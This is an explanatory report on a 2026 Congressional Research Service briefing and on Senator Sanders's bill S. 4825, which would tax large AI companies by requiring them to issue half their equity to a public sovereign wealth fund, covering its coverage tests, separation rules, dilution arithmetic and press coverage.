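# The August 2026 Congressional Research Service report on government stakes in AI companies and the Sanders bill for a 50% public share

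## What is the report, and what does it say about the bill?

In August 2026 the research staff of the US Congress published a two-page briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). It covers the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) investment and ways the federal government might come to own part of the companies behind it. One paragraph describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, had introduced ten weeks earlier. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require large AI companies to give half of their equity to a fund that the government manages for the public. Equity is ownership of a company, in the form of stock in a corporation or a claim on the capital or profits of a partnership. Neither chamber of Congress has passed the bill.

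The briefing is a secondhand account of the bill, and news stories about the briefing are thirdhand. Some of the bill's content changes in the retelling, so it helps to know what kind of document the briefing is before reading what it says about the bill.

### The Congressional Research Service and its briefing

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is a legislative branch agency within the Library of Congress. By law it works exclusively for Congress, according to a West Texas A&M University library guide, and it serves members and committees of both chambers regardless of party. Its staff may not take research requests from the public, and the CRS's *About Site & FAQs* directs journalists to a press address. Anyone may reprint its reports because works of the US government carry no copyright.

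IANS, the Indian news agency that covered the briefing on 29 August, called it a "congressional report". That description is fair but incomplete, because no member or committee of Congress signed the report or voted on it. CRS analysts do not advise Congress to pass or reject a bill, whereas a Senate committee's report usually includes a recommendation.

Eva Su, a Specialist in Financial Economics, wrote the report (IF13301, dated 28 August 2026) as an In Focus, a CRS briefing of about two pages. The first half covers capital spending, stock prices and how an AI slump might spread to banks and households. Su cites an estimate that large US technology companies spent $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and a projection that worldwide spending will exceed $1 trillion in 2026. She compares the boom to those in canals, railways and dot-com companies, all of which ended in market corrections.

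She then turns to "Policy Design for AI Equity Sharing", which covers what she calls selected examples: policy papers from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, the Sanders bill, a proposal for a self-regulatory body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and President Trump's reported talks with the industry about government stakes. A longer part describes what the government already does, including the Commerce Department's $8.9 billion equity investment in the chipmaker Intel and the special share with governance rights that it received when Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. The last part, "Considerations for Congress", is two paragraphs long and does not mention the Sanders bill.

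Su devotes four sentences to the bill, about 90 words in a report of well over a thousand, and gives more room to existing deals in minerals, chips and quantum computing. That seems reasonable for a survey of government stakes, most of which the government has bought or negotiated, but the report explains very little about the only legislation it covers.

### The paragraph on S. 4825

Under S. 4825, as Su describes it, "certain AI companies" would give up half of their equity in a "one-time transfer". The shares would go to a government-managed sovereign wealth fund overseen by a seven-member commission.

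The word "certain" summarizes several pages of definitions in the bill. The bill's term is "applicable AI company", which it defines by line of business and by AI-related gross receipts of more than $200 million a year. That test could cover considerably more companies, including some in data centers, chips and robotics, than the few famous ones suggested by Sanders's phrase "the largest AI companies".

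"Transfer" is also Su's word. The paragraph never mentions that the bill is a tax, which is its most consequential omission. The bill would amend the Internal Revenue Code to impose what its drafters call an excise tax. An excise is a tax on a particular good or activity, such as gasoline or tobacco, rather than on a person's or company's whole income. Excises are normally paid in money, but a covered company would pay this one by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the government held half of all the company's outstanding equity.

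The bill requires companies to "transfer" half their equity, but they can settle this tax only with newly issued shares, not with stock taken from present shareholders. Issuing new shares to the government causes dilution, which means that each existing owner's percentage of the company falls. Suppose a company has 100 shares and an early employee owns ten of them. If the company issues another 100 to the government, the employee still owns ten shares, but their stake drops from 10 percent to 5 percent. The employee loses half of their claim on the company's future profits and half of their voting power.

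Sanders also calls the tax "one-time", which is accurate for the initial payment. But the Senate text of the bill includes an "additional tax" that a covered company would owe whenever it later issues more equity, including stock it gives employees as pay. This would prevent the company from diluting the public's 50% stake by issuing new shares. A company that pays its engineers partly in stock would, in practice, owe the additional tax indefinitely.

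The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, which Fortune (2026) defines as a state-owned investment vehicle that manages public assets. It lists Norway, China, the United Arab Emirates, Texas and New Mexico as examples. The best-known funds, such as Norway's and Alaska's, invest oil revenue and use the returns for public purposes. The fund in the Sanders bill (the Fund) would receive its stock as payment of a tax, rather than buying it on the market with public money as a typical fund does.

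Su is right that a seven-member commission would be in charge, but "overseen" is a little weak because the Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the Fund directly and cast its votes. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists that congressional leaders supply.

The paragraph's second sentence is the least accurate, where Su says, "As the fund's value grows, it will directly pay out to the public." The bill authorizes annual spending equal to 5 percent of the Fund's average market value, less administrative costs, whether that value has risen or fallen. The Fund would not pay anybody directly, and payments are not guaranteed. The bill only authorizes appropriations, so Congress would have to pass another law to release the money, and that law could direct it to health care, education or housing as well as to checks.

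Su's sentence may be a condensed version of Sanders' own publicity. In Sanders' *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, the newspaper article in which he announced the bill, growth plays a different role than in Su's sentence. The Fund makes direct payments first, then pays for wider social programs as it earns more. His office's press release reduces the scheme to "a 5% annual dividend" that could provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America.

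Su's third sentence, on voting rights, board representation and other governance rights, matches the bill's text. These powers are central to the bill's purpose, since Sanders wants the public to be able to stop corporate decisions as well as profit from them. Su lists the rights but doesn't mention that purpose or the goals the Commission would have to pursue when using them, such as worker welfare and public safety.

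Su ends the paragraph by writing that, if the bill became law, companies subject to the requirement, or their shareholders, "may challenge its constitutionality". She does not identify a clause, cite a case or estimate anyone's chances. Su is a financial economist, and her one sentence is no substitute for the long analyses that CRS lawyers write on such questions. Hardly anyone disputes her prediction. The two law professors whose work lies behind the bill expected lawsuits over whether such a tax is a taking (government seizure of private property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation) or a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

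Su's four sentences omit one large provision. A company with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days, so that the public received half of the AI business alone. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presents this breakup as one of three "crucial things" the bill would do. It might disrupt a company like Google or Microsoft more than issuing the shares would.

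### How the press retold it

The coverage gave the bill more prominence than Su did. IANS (2026) opened with the 50 percent stake and said the report "warns the measure could face constitutional challenges". "Warns" suggests that CRS had examined the bill and found a weakness, but CRS made no such finding. Su's "may" suggests only that lawsuits are possible. Further down the story, IANS described this more accurately, writing that companies or shareholders "could challenge" the law.

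*Congress Weighs Public Stake in AI's Potential Wealth Boom* (2026), from the payments and finance trade publication PYMNTS, has a different problem, because it attributes questions to CRS that are not in the text of 28 August. According to PYMNTS, CRS told lawmakers they would have to determine which companies should take part, what form federal stakes should take, and whether the government should use governance rights "or remain a passive investor". These questions are sensible, and the last is perhaps the most important one about any public stake. In the closing section of the CRS text, Su instead asks Congress to weigh fair distribution, international competitiveness, incentives for innovation and "broader societal questions", and then returns to the danger of boom and bust.

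The PYMNTS writer most likely added the questions and attributed them to CRS by mistake. CRS does revise its briefings, and its website keeps every version published since 2018, according to a library catalogue entry for an earlier briefing, Barrios and Sutherland's *Hong Kong economic and trade offices* (2023). But no later version of Su's briefing has surfaced, and the CRS web text has the same date and closing section as the PDF. PYMNTS also dates the report to Friday 28 August. The briefing's footer reads "Version 3" and "New", so the number probably counts internal drafts rather than earlier public editions.

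Coverage of the report also differs from its text in smaller ways. PYMNTS names Google as the source of the plan for a self-regulatory body, while Su refers only to "one proposal" and links to a news story. PYMNTS also says the White House is proposing public stakes, while Su reports discussions with no published details. Legis1 (2026), a legislative news service, adds figures for a possible 5 percent government stake in OpenAI that are not in the CRS text, and leaves out the Sanders bill.

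IANS and PYMNTS both repeated the error about payments. They reported that the Fund would pay the public as its holdings gain value, but didn't mention that Congress would first have to pass an appropriation. Reporters tend not to check CRS's summary of a bill against the bill itself because CRS has a mostly deserved reputation for care.

### Where the bill came from

The idea came to the Senate from a law journal article, *Sharing the Algorithm*, by Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University and Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis. The *Columbia Journal of Tax Law* published it on 30 December 2025, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms* (2026). Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed that AI companies pay a one-time tax in equity. They reasoned that income tax reaches young technology companies late,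 because these companies lose money for years before making a profit, and that regulators often act after the damage is done. An owner with a seat on the board, they argued, sees information earlier and can object before a decision takes effect.

Polcz openly hoped that politicians would take up the idea. The Free Beacon reports that in April 2026 she posted a shorter version online with the words "Know any lawmakers looking to tax AI? We've got a proposal for them."

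Sanders announced his bill in a *New York Times* article on 1 June 2026. The copy on his Senate website credits the idea only to "scholars", but TaxProf Blog's *Bearer-Friend and Polcz on Taxing Ai* and the Free Beacon both treat this as a reference to the two professors' work. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the article included neither a size threshold for companies nor an account of who would govern the shares. The text of the bill, released on 18 June, added both, along with the rule on splitting up mixed businesses.

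Much of that text follows the law article closely. The bill includes Bearer-Friend and Polcz's suggestion that companies issue the government the same classes of stock, in the same proportions, as their existing owners hold. It also includes their suggestions to exempt firms below some level of revenue, make large buyers of AI products report their purchases so that the tax authorities can find the sellers, and place the shares in a publicly managed fund.

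The professors did not set a rate, which they called largely a political question, but they wrote that they "do not envision a controlling interest". They thought a higher rate would give the public more voice and more compensation but would also discourage private investment. Sanders adopted their instrument at a rate apparently higher than they had in mind. Half of the equity is close to control, since a holder of half the votes can block any ordinary motion but needs one more vote to pass one.

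Bearer-Friend and Polcz welcome the bill in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* as having "put our idea into practice", and defend the 50 percent stake for the money and influence it would bring. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), they again say the bill came from their idea, and they argue against the smaller, voluntary stakes that Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have discussed. Sanders, who met Altman in June, told NPR in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman was "not enthusiastic".

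### The argument from collective knowledge

Sanders argues for public ownership on the grounds that AI is built from the work of many millions of people over generations. Companies train their models on books, songs, journalism, computer code, scientific papers and ordinary conversation, mostly, he says, without permission, acknowledgment or payment. He quotes Altman's description of the training material as humanity's "collective experience, knowledge" and learning. He considers a product made from shared knowledge a public resource, and reasons that "when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth". The bill's findings open with the same sentence and go on to declare AI itself a public resource.

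This is a strong argument against the idea that AI fortunes are purely the reward of their founders' ingenuity, since a language model would be worthless without its training text. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that lawsuits by individual authors depend on the facts of each case and will probably leave most creators with nothing. They therefore argue that the remedy should go to society as a whole, which suffered the loss.

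The comparison with oil is weaker. Alaska and Norway collect money from petroleum to which the state has legal rights. Nobody owns human knowledge in general, and the owner of a particular book or song, if it has one, is usually a private person or company. The Free Beacon points out that some of the injured parties, such as the *New York Times*, are prosperous and already in court. A payment to every resident would compensate a novelist whose work trained a model no differently from a neighbor who has never written anything. The professors accept that result because, they argue, AI developers have also used everyone's faces, voices and conversations.

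Two further gaps are harder to close. The knowledge belongs to humanity, and much of it was written outside the United States, but the proceeds would go to Americans. The tax would also fall on companies that make chips or industrial robots, some of which have not trained a large model on anyone's books. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede in their article that chipmakers do not necessarily own any of the algorithms that run on their hardware. One can reply that chip profits now depend on AI models, and so indirectly on the same training material, but by that reasoning an electricity company would also owe the public a share.

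Most importantly, the argument does not justify a particular percentage. It supports some public claim on AI wealth, but a cash tax or a 5 percent stake might satisfy that claim. To justify 50 percent, Sanders needs his separate argument about power, which is that a few executives should not decide the technology's future alone and that the public needs enough votes to stop them.

### The bill's progress in Congress

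The bill has moved very little. The day after its release, a reporter found no bill number, committee or cosponsors (Beecher Local, *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies*, 2026). The official U.S. Senate record now lists it as S. 4825, introduced on 18 June 2026, and BillTrack50 (2026), a site that tracks legislation, shows that it was referred the same day to the Committee on Finance, which handles tax bills. In mid-August BillTrack50 still listed Sanders as the only sponsor and showed no action after the referral.

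There is no sign of a hearing or a vote since then, and the bill had not become law by early December 2026. No companion bill has appeared in the House of Representatives, which matters more than it would for most legislation because the Constitution requires revenue bills to begin there. Sanders told reporters in June that he was talking to other senators, but Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

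The bill has little time left. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that it has not passed by then lapse. Sanders could reintroduce the same text in the 120th Congress, where it would receive a new number and start over in committee.

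## Which companies would have to hand over shares?

The Congressional Research Service report names no company that would owe the tax. It lists eight firms (NVIDIA, Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta Platforms and Micron) to show how much of the stock market's value sits in a few technology companies. IANS repeated the list in its story, and readers could mistake it for a list of companies that would owe the tax. It would be a poor guide to that, since it leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not publicly traded in August.

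### The $200 million test

Under the U.S. Senate text of the bill, a covered company is any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million in gross receipts in a calendar year from one or more of four fields: AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics. The test applies to tax years that begin after 31 December 2025.

Gross receipts are sales before costs, so a company that loses billions can still qualify. A single year above $200 million is enough, and that threshold does not rise with inflation. A sole proprietor would owe nothing, however large the business.

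A company could not avoid the tax by splitting into small subsidiaries, because the bill adds up the receipts of all businesses under common control (generally more than 50 percent ownership). This rule comes from the tax code, which already treats such businesses as a single employer for some purposes. Three sister companies with $80 million each in AI receipts would have a combined $240 million, and all three would owe the tax. A small AI subsidiary of a large group would also have its receipts counted with the rest of the group's.

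Which receipts count is less clear. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* gives the threshold as $200 million of "annual AI revenue", and an Associated Press story (2026) gives it as $200 million of "annual AI sales". But the bill itself counts all the receipts of any trade or business "engaged in activities related to" the four fields. Suppose a chipmaker sells $900 million of chips for cars and $100 million of chips for AI data centers, all from the same factories. Its AI sales are below the threshold. But if the whole chip operation is one business engaged in activities related to AI computing, the full $1 billion counts and the company owes half its equity.

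The sponsors probably meant the narrower reading, because the U.S. Senate summary of the bill also refers to "annual AI sales". But a court would start from the text, which does not explain how to separate one business from another.

### The four fields

An *AI data center* is all the buildings, equipment and other fixed items that the same owner or operator controls on one site or on connected sites, regardless of the number of tenants. A site qualifies if somebody develops or operates AI models there "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. It also qualifies if it has a power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and either equipment that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or a cooling system that brings liquid to the hardware.

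The second route does not require any AI. A 25-megawatt bitcoin mine with liquid-cooled machines would legally count as an AI data center, and so would a weather service's supercomputer hall of that size. The wording matches the Senate text of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders introduced in March 2026 to stop the construction of new data centers. Power and cooling are sensible criteria for a construction ban, since a building strains the local grid whatever runs inside it, but they are a less precise way to identify who profits from AI.

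*AI computing infrastructure* means semiconductors, integrated circuits and products that contain them, such as computers, networking equipment and storage systems, if they "will be used" in an AI data center or in training or deploying models at scale. Whether a product counts therefore depends on how the buyer uses it, which a company that sells through distributors may not know. The definition also has no lower limit, so even a security camera in an AI data center could count, because it contains integrated circuits.

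The bill defines *AI services* as developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Some plain-text copies of the bill show the number as "1025" because the conversion dropped the superscript.

The Treasury would have to adjust the threshold every year, in coordination with the Commerce Department, to keep it equivalent to 10^25 operations as training methods improve. Better methods produce an equally capable model with less computing, so the threshold would presumably fall over time.

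*Advanced robotics* means automated or semi-automated mechanical systems that use AI to do commercial or industrial work partly or wholly without direct human control. This category has no computing threshold. To be covered, a business must be researching, producing or manufacturing such systems, so a warehouse that only buys robots should not be covered.

### Applying the test

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the clearest case. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). At that quarter's average of about $185 million a day, Anthropic would pass the annual threshold in two days.

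Nvidia is nearly as easy a case, since AI data centers run on its chips. It is harder to say how far down the supply chain the tax would go. Su cites $420 billion in AI infrastructure spending in 2025. A supplier of computers, cables with chips in them or cooling controllers that won one two-thousandth of that would have taken in $210 million. Many such suppliers are little-known companies that nobody would call AI companies.

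The big cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, qualify in more than one way. They own data centers, and they also resell Anthropic's models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Reselling is "distribution", so they would be providing AI services even if they had never trained a model. Anthropic alone owes the three at least $269 billion for computing, so they easily pass the $200 million test.

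Apple is the least certain of the eight firms on Su's list to have to hand over shares. That would depend on how much computing went into the models it develops or distributes, and on how its own data centers are built and used.

A robot maker that sells only conventional welding arms, which repeat a programmed movement, falls outside the definition. If it adds a line of arms that use AI to decide how to handle each part, that line is covered, but as with the chipmaker, it is unclear whether the company's other sales count too. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, would clearly be large enough because it belongs to Alphabet, and its receipts would be counted together with Google's.

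The last case is a small firm that adapts a free, openly published model, say for reading medical scans. The bill does not distinguish between building a model and customizing one, so if training the original model took more than 10^25 operations, the firm is selling a model above the threshold. It would still owe nothing with $5 million in sales, but would owe half its equity with $201 million.

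The bill also leaves unclear whether it covers a software company that builds no model and instead pays to send its customers' questions to another company's model. This could count as distributing a model or merely as using one. The answer would affect a large part of the software industry, which now works this way.

The definition also isn't limited to American companies, so taken literally it would cover a Taiwanese chipmaker. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, because the bill has separate rules for companies that move abroad, and those rules would have little purpose if foreign companies already owed the tax. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, also reads the bill as a tax on domestic AI activities.

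### Splitting AI from everything else

Many covered companies also sell groceries, advertising or cars. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, require each of them to complete a "structural separation". Existing companies would have 90 days from the date the bill became law. Others would have 90 days from the date they first met the definition. After separation, a covered company could not:

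1. conduct any business outside the AI fields;
2. own equity in, give credit to or otherwise finance any business other than "the applicable AI trade or business";
3. have as an owner any entity that engages in another business;
4. share an officer or director with any entity that is not a covered company;
5. take part in a joint venture with any entity that is not a covered company.

The tax would apply only to the separated AI company. For example, the public would own half of Amazon's AI business but none of its online shop.

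Ninety days is very little time for a company to divide its staff, patents, debts, leases and contracts, and a public company also has to prepare audited accounts for the new business. AT&T took two years, from January 1982 to January 1984, to break up its telephone monopoly after agreeing to do so. The bill does not expressly let the FTC grant extra time.

The bill also leaves unclear what happens to a company that misses the deadline. One sentence rules out any tax until the separation is complete. The next imposes the tax on the separated company when the separation is complete or the deadline arrives, whichever is earlier. The second sentence is clearly meant to stop companies from avoiding the tax by delaying, but a company that has not split has no separated business to tax.

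Some of the conditions are stricter than they look. A model developer that gives a law firm 30 days to pay its bill would be giving credit to a business outside AI. A director of an AI company could not also sit on the board of a hospital or university. The bill would not stop them from joining the board of a rival AI company, but the Clayton Act already prohibits competitors from sharing directors, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out. A covered company could probably invest in a small AI start-up but not form a joint venture with it, because the start-up would be too small to be covered itself.

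The conditions still allow ordinary trade. Amazon's retail business could keep renting computers from Amazon's former AI business, as any other customer does, so a separation would not have to cut off a retailer or a search engine from the AI it relies on. The two sides would have different owners, though, and would have to negotiate prices for services they now share without charge.

### Who could still own an AI company?

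The bill's condition on who can own a covered company would change the industry most. It requires that the company "is not held by any entity engaged in any business other than" the AI business. The bill sets no minimum percentage, so even one share held by such an entity would violate the condition. Leddy lists the condition among the separation rules without comment, and the sponsors' summary omits it.

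Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. A group of technology companies that includes Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices also agreed to put $26 billion into Anthropic's stock market listing in November. Because Amazon runs shops and Google sells advertising, both would have 90 days to sell their stakes or hand the shares to their own shareholders. Other AI companies would be selling at the same time, and few large buyers would be left.

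Google might hope to keep its Anthropic shares by moving them into its own separated AI company. But a covered company may own equity only in "the applicable AI trade or business", which could be read two ways. If it means any AI business, the new Google AI company could hold Anthropic shares, and so could Nvidia. If it means the company's own business, AI companies could not own shares in one another.

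The restriction could also affect the institutions that own most large public companies. On a literal reading, an insurer, a bank or a university that runs a hospital could not own any Nvidia shares, because each is plainly in another business. Index funds and pension funds have a better argument for keeping theirs, since courts in tax cases have generally not treated managing one's own investments as a business. But the bill's wording is "any business", so a fund manager could not be confident of winning. The restriction applies only to entities, so founders, employees and small investors could keep shares they own as individuals.

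The literal reading can't be right, because it would also exclude the Fund. The Fund would belong to the federal government, which delivers mail and sells electricity. Judges try to avoid interpreting one part of a law in a way that defeats another, so they would probably take "held by" to mean something like "controlled by", as in a holding company. On that reading, Alphabet could not remain the parent of Google's AI business, but an insurer could own 1 percent of it.

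This was most likely the drafters' aim. In their law article, Bearer-Friend and Polcz had suggested a milder option, in which a company would move its AI into a new entity and give the government part of it while the parent kept the rest. They saw a risk that the parent could shift profits out of the new entity, and because the government would be the only outside owner, no other shareholder would have a reason to complain. Forbidding the parent to own the AI business removes that risk. A rule against controlling owners would have done the same without putting every insurer's shares in doubt.

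### How large is "largest"?

Sanders consistently describes his targets as "the largest AI companies". In a press release, his office wrote of taking decisions away from "fewer than a dozen Big Tech oligarchs". Polcz and Bearer-Friend also write that the bill would apply to the "biggest" AI companies, but none of these sources provides a list.

Critics say the bill goes much further. Axios writes that the government would get half of "everything from Amazon to Nvidia to Microsoft to SpaceX". American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, expects the tax to extend beyond the industry's leading firms. *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, from the free-market think tank R Street, also lists Dell, IBM, Tesla and Waymo among the companies affected.

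The critics are right about the number of companies, but Sanders is closer to the truth about the money, because a few giants account for most of the industry's value and would supply most of the Fund's. Still, a $200 million threshold is strangely low if the aim is to tax giants. The tax's title refers to "systemically important" AI activity, and it is hard to see how a maker of server cooling equipment with $210 million in sales fits that description. Congress could raise the threshold a hundredfold, to $20 billion, and Anthropic would still owe the tax, since the Milwaukee Sun reports that it had $33.24 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

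A low threshold could give the public its half of a small company before the company grew and its shares became expensive, but the tax has no gradual start. A company owes nothing at $199 million in AI receipts and half its shares at $201 million. Owners near the threshold would have good reason to turn away customers in December, or to sell a division to someone they do not control. The bill has no provision for returning the shares if sales later fall, so owners could permanently lose half the company because of one exceptional year.

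Some criticism of the bill is wrong. The government would take equity only in Amazon's AI business, as Axios itself notes, so Axios overstates the case when it refers to half of Amazon. Gross receipts determine which AI companies owe the tax, but the companies would pay in new shares and keep their cash. R Street is therefore wrong to write that the bill "levies the tax on their gross receipts", leaving them without money to reinvest. The new shares may still make it harder to raise money from investors.

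A much stronger objection is that AI and non-AI businesses are hard to separate. Axios compares the task to separating online from offline business in 1998, shortly before that distinction lost most of its meaning. R Street argues that large companies now build AI into almost all their services, and that a split would end the internal subsidies that pay for much of their computing.

The definitions help a little with this. A spam filter or shopping recommendation that runs on a small model falls below 10^25 operations, so it could stay with the non-AI business. They help much less with data centers. Google runs its search engine, email and video service in large computing halls, and any hall with more than 20 megawatts and liquid cooling belongs on the AI side, even if it only stores videos. A search engine that writes its answers with a large model could go on either side. Google would want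 it on the non-AI side, to keep the government from owning half of one of its most profitable products, but the government would have to agree.

### Leaving it to the Treasury

Bearer-Friend and Polcz anticipated much of this. They write that narrow definitions of AI miss much of the field, while broad ones, such as a machine that does tasks requiring intelligence, could include almost anything. They do not see this as a reason to give up, because the income tax has the same problem. The tax code's section on gross income gives examples instead of a real definition, and the Treasury, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the courts have worked out the rest over time. They propose letting the Treasury define an AI firm and revise its rules as companies find ways around them.

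They also suggest that if a firm tells investors, customers or journalists that its product runs on AI, the IRS could use those statements against it when it claims on its tax return that it is not an AI firm. The reports that the bill requires from large buyers would provide a second check. According to the U.S. Senate summary, the threshold for reporting is $25 million of AI purchases in a year.

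The professors suggest two ways to exempt small firms. The law could apply only to companies that build foundation models, the large general models that others adapt, or it could exempt any firm with revenue below a set level. Sanders chose the revenue exemption. The professors call it a "zero bracket", but the zero bracket of an income tax exempts everyone's first dollars of income. Under the bill, a company that crosses the threshold owes shares based on all of its equity.

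The professors' proposal covers chipmakers more narrowly than the bill does. It would tax a supplier only if more than a certain percentage of its revenue came from AI firms, while the bill uses a fixed dollar amount. Under the bill, an electronics company with $50 billion in sales could owe the tax because of $201 million in AI equipment, or 0.4 percent of its business. The professors' version would spare that company and most of the obscure suppliers whose main customers aren't AI firms, but it would still tax Nvidia.

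The bill lets the Treasury write regulations for the tax, and sensible ones could fix several of the oddities above, such as the security camera and the bitcoin mine. That power does not cover the five separation conditions, which are outside the tax code and under the FTC. It is also weaker since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law and decide for themselves what it means. A company about to lose half its equity would sue over an unfavorable rule, and a judge, not the Treasury, would then decide what "at scale" means.

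## How would half of a company's equity reach the Fund?

A covered company would pay the tax in new shares, which the Treasury would put in the Fund. The U.S. Senate text rules out payment in existing stock, including shares the company has bought back from investors.

Paying in shares suits young AI companies, which often have little spare cash. R Street cites leaked accounts that put OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at 160 percent, presumably of revenue. Such a company would struggle to pay any large tax in cash. The Treasury would also not need to value the company to set the tax, because the tax would be half the shares, whatever they were worth. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that large firms routinely issue stock, so compliance would cost them little.

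### How many new shares?

American Action Forum points out that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more to give the government half. Issuing 50 would bring the total to 150 and leave the government with only a third.

The general rule takes a line of algebra. Let N be the number of shares outstanding, r the fraction the public should own, and x the number of new shares. After the issue there are N + x shares and the government holds x of them, so:

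x / (N + x) = r

Solving for x gives:

x = N × r / (1 − r)

At 50 percent, r / (1 − r) equals 1, so the company issues as many new shares as it already has. For every 100 existing shares, it would issue about 5.3 new ones for a 5 percent stake, 25 for a 20 percent stake, and 150 for a 60 percent stake.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares that trade at $100, so investors value it at $10 billion. It issues another 100 million shares to the Treasury and receives nothing in return. The company still has the same computers, patents and contracts, so if investors still value it at $10 billion, each of the 200 million shares is worth $50. The stake of a founder with 10 million shares falls from 10 percent, worth $1 billion, to 5 percent, worth $500 million. The Fund gains $5 billion, and the original shareholders, who include pension savers, together lose the same amount.

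If the company had instead sold the 100 million new shares for $100 each, as in an ordinary stock sale, it would have collected $10 billion in cash and the share price would have stayed at $100. The founder's percentage would still have halved, but their shares would have kept their value.

The $50 price assumes the company's total value stays the same, and it might not. Phillip Magness, an economist at the Independent Institute, told the news service The Center Square that the tax would lower the market valuations on which Sanders bases his estimates. If investors expected the government's votes to cut profits and lowered their valuation of the company to $8 billion, each share would be worth $40 and the Fund's half would be worth $4 billion. Much of the fall in the share price would come before the company issued any new shares. If traders thought the bill had an even chance of becoming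 law, they would pay about $75 for a share that would be worth either $100 or $50.

### The tax on later shares

In GW Today's *Ask a GW Expert* (2026), Bearer-Friend describes the professors' own proposal as a one-time tax. In their article, they argue for charging it only once because even a low annual tax would eventually give the government control. The bill's additional tax on later issues of stock recurs but avoids that problem. A covered company would have to issue one new share to the Fund for each new share it issued to anyone else, which would keep the government's stake at half.

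A company that gave its engineers 4 million shares would therefore owe the Fund 4 million too. The tax would apply when an employee receives the stock, regardless of when the company promised it, so it would cover options and stock grants that predate the law. A company could not avoid the tax by giving staff shares it had bought back, because the bill treats any stock delivered under an award as newly issued. Cash bonuses tied to the share price would not trigger the tax, so many companies would probably switch to them.

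The matching rule would cost more when a company sells stock to raise money. Suppose the company above, after paying the initial tax, has 200 million shares at $50 and wants to raise $1 billion from new investors. Because each share they buy would create a free one for the Fund, they would pay only $45 a share and receive about 22.2 million shares. The company would then be worth $11 billion. The Fund's half would be worth $5.5 billion, a gain of $500 million for which it paid nothing, while the existing private owners' shares would fall in value from $5 billion to $4.5 billion.

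In effect, the company's private owners would pay a 50 percent tax on any money it raised by selling stock. If a covered company sold $10 billion of new stock, its existing private owners would lose $5 billion to the Fund. The company would therefore borrow instead where it could, leaving it more exposed if AI revenue fell short of expectations. The sponsors' summary of the bill doesn't mention this additional tax.

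The Fund needs some protection, because a company could otherwise issue shares cheaply to favored investors until the public's half was worth very little. But a sale at full price doesn't reduce the value of the Fund's shares. Without the matching rule, the $1 billion sale would reduce the Fund's stake from 50 percent to about 45 percent of a more valuable company, and its shares would still be worth $5 billion. A rule that applied only to stock issued below market value would protect the Fund's money at a much lower cost to companies. It wouldn't protect the Fund's voting power, which is presumably why the drafters went further.

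### Which kind of shares?

Many technology companies have more than one class of stock, often so that founders can keep control while owning a minority of the shares. A covered company would have to issue shares of every class to the Fund, in proportion to the existing shares of each class.

A company might have 90 million ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 million founder's shares with ten votes each. The founder would then cast 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 53 percent. Under the bill, the Fund would receive 90 million ordinary shares and 10 million ten-vote shares. It would have half of all votes, and the founder would drop to 26 percent. If the Fund received 100 million ordinary shares instead, it and the founder would have about 34 percent each.

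The rule on classes also affects who gets paid when a company does badly. Investors in private start-ups usually hold preferred stock, which entitles them to recover their money before ordinary shareholders receive anything from a sale. Suppose investors paid $2 billion for preferred stock and someone later buys the company for $2 billion. Normally the investors would get all their money back. Under the bill, the Fund's matching preferred stock would have an equal claim, so the investors and the Fund would each receive $1 billion. Employees with ordinary shares would get nothing unless the price exceeded $4 billion.

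Bearer-Friend and Polcz considered three designs. The government could receive stock that copies the company's existing share classes, take a stake in a new entity holding only the company's AI, or receive a special security. Congress would write the terms of that security, such as board seats, votes and a right to profits.

A separate AI entity would limit the public's stake to AI, and Congress could require every company to use the same legal form. This approach might also work for nonprofits, which have no stock to copy. The professors gave OpenAI as an example of that difficulty, though its business is now in a for-profit company with shares. One risk is that the parent would shift profits away from the entity. The professors also worried that the entity's shares would be less valuable because nobody could trade them.

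A special security would let Congress choose exactly which powers the government received. Congress could leave out voting rights entirely, as three other law professors, Brian Galle, David Gamage and Darien Shanske, did in their proposal for paying wealth taxes in kind. But corporations, partnerships and limited liability companies would each need their own version of the security.

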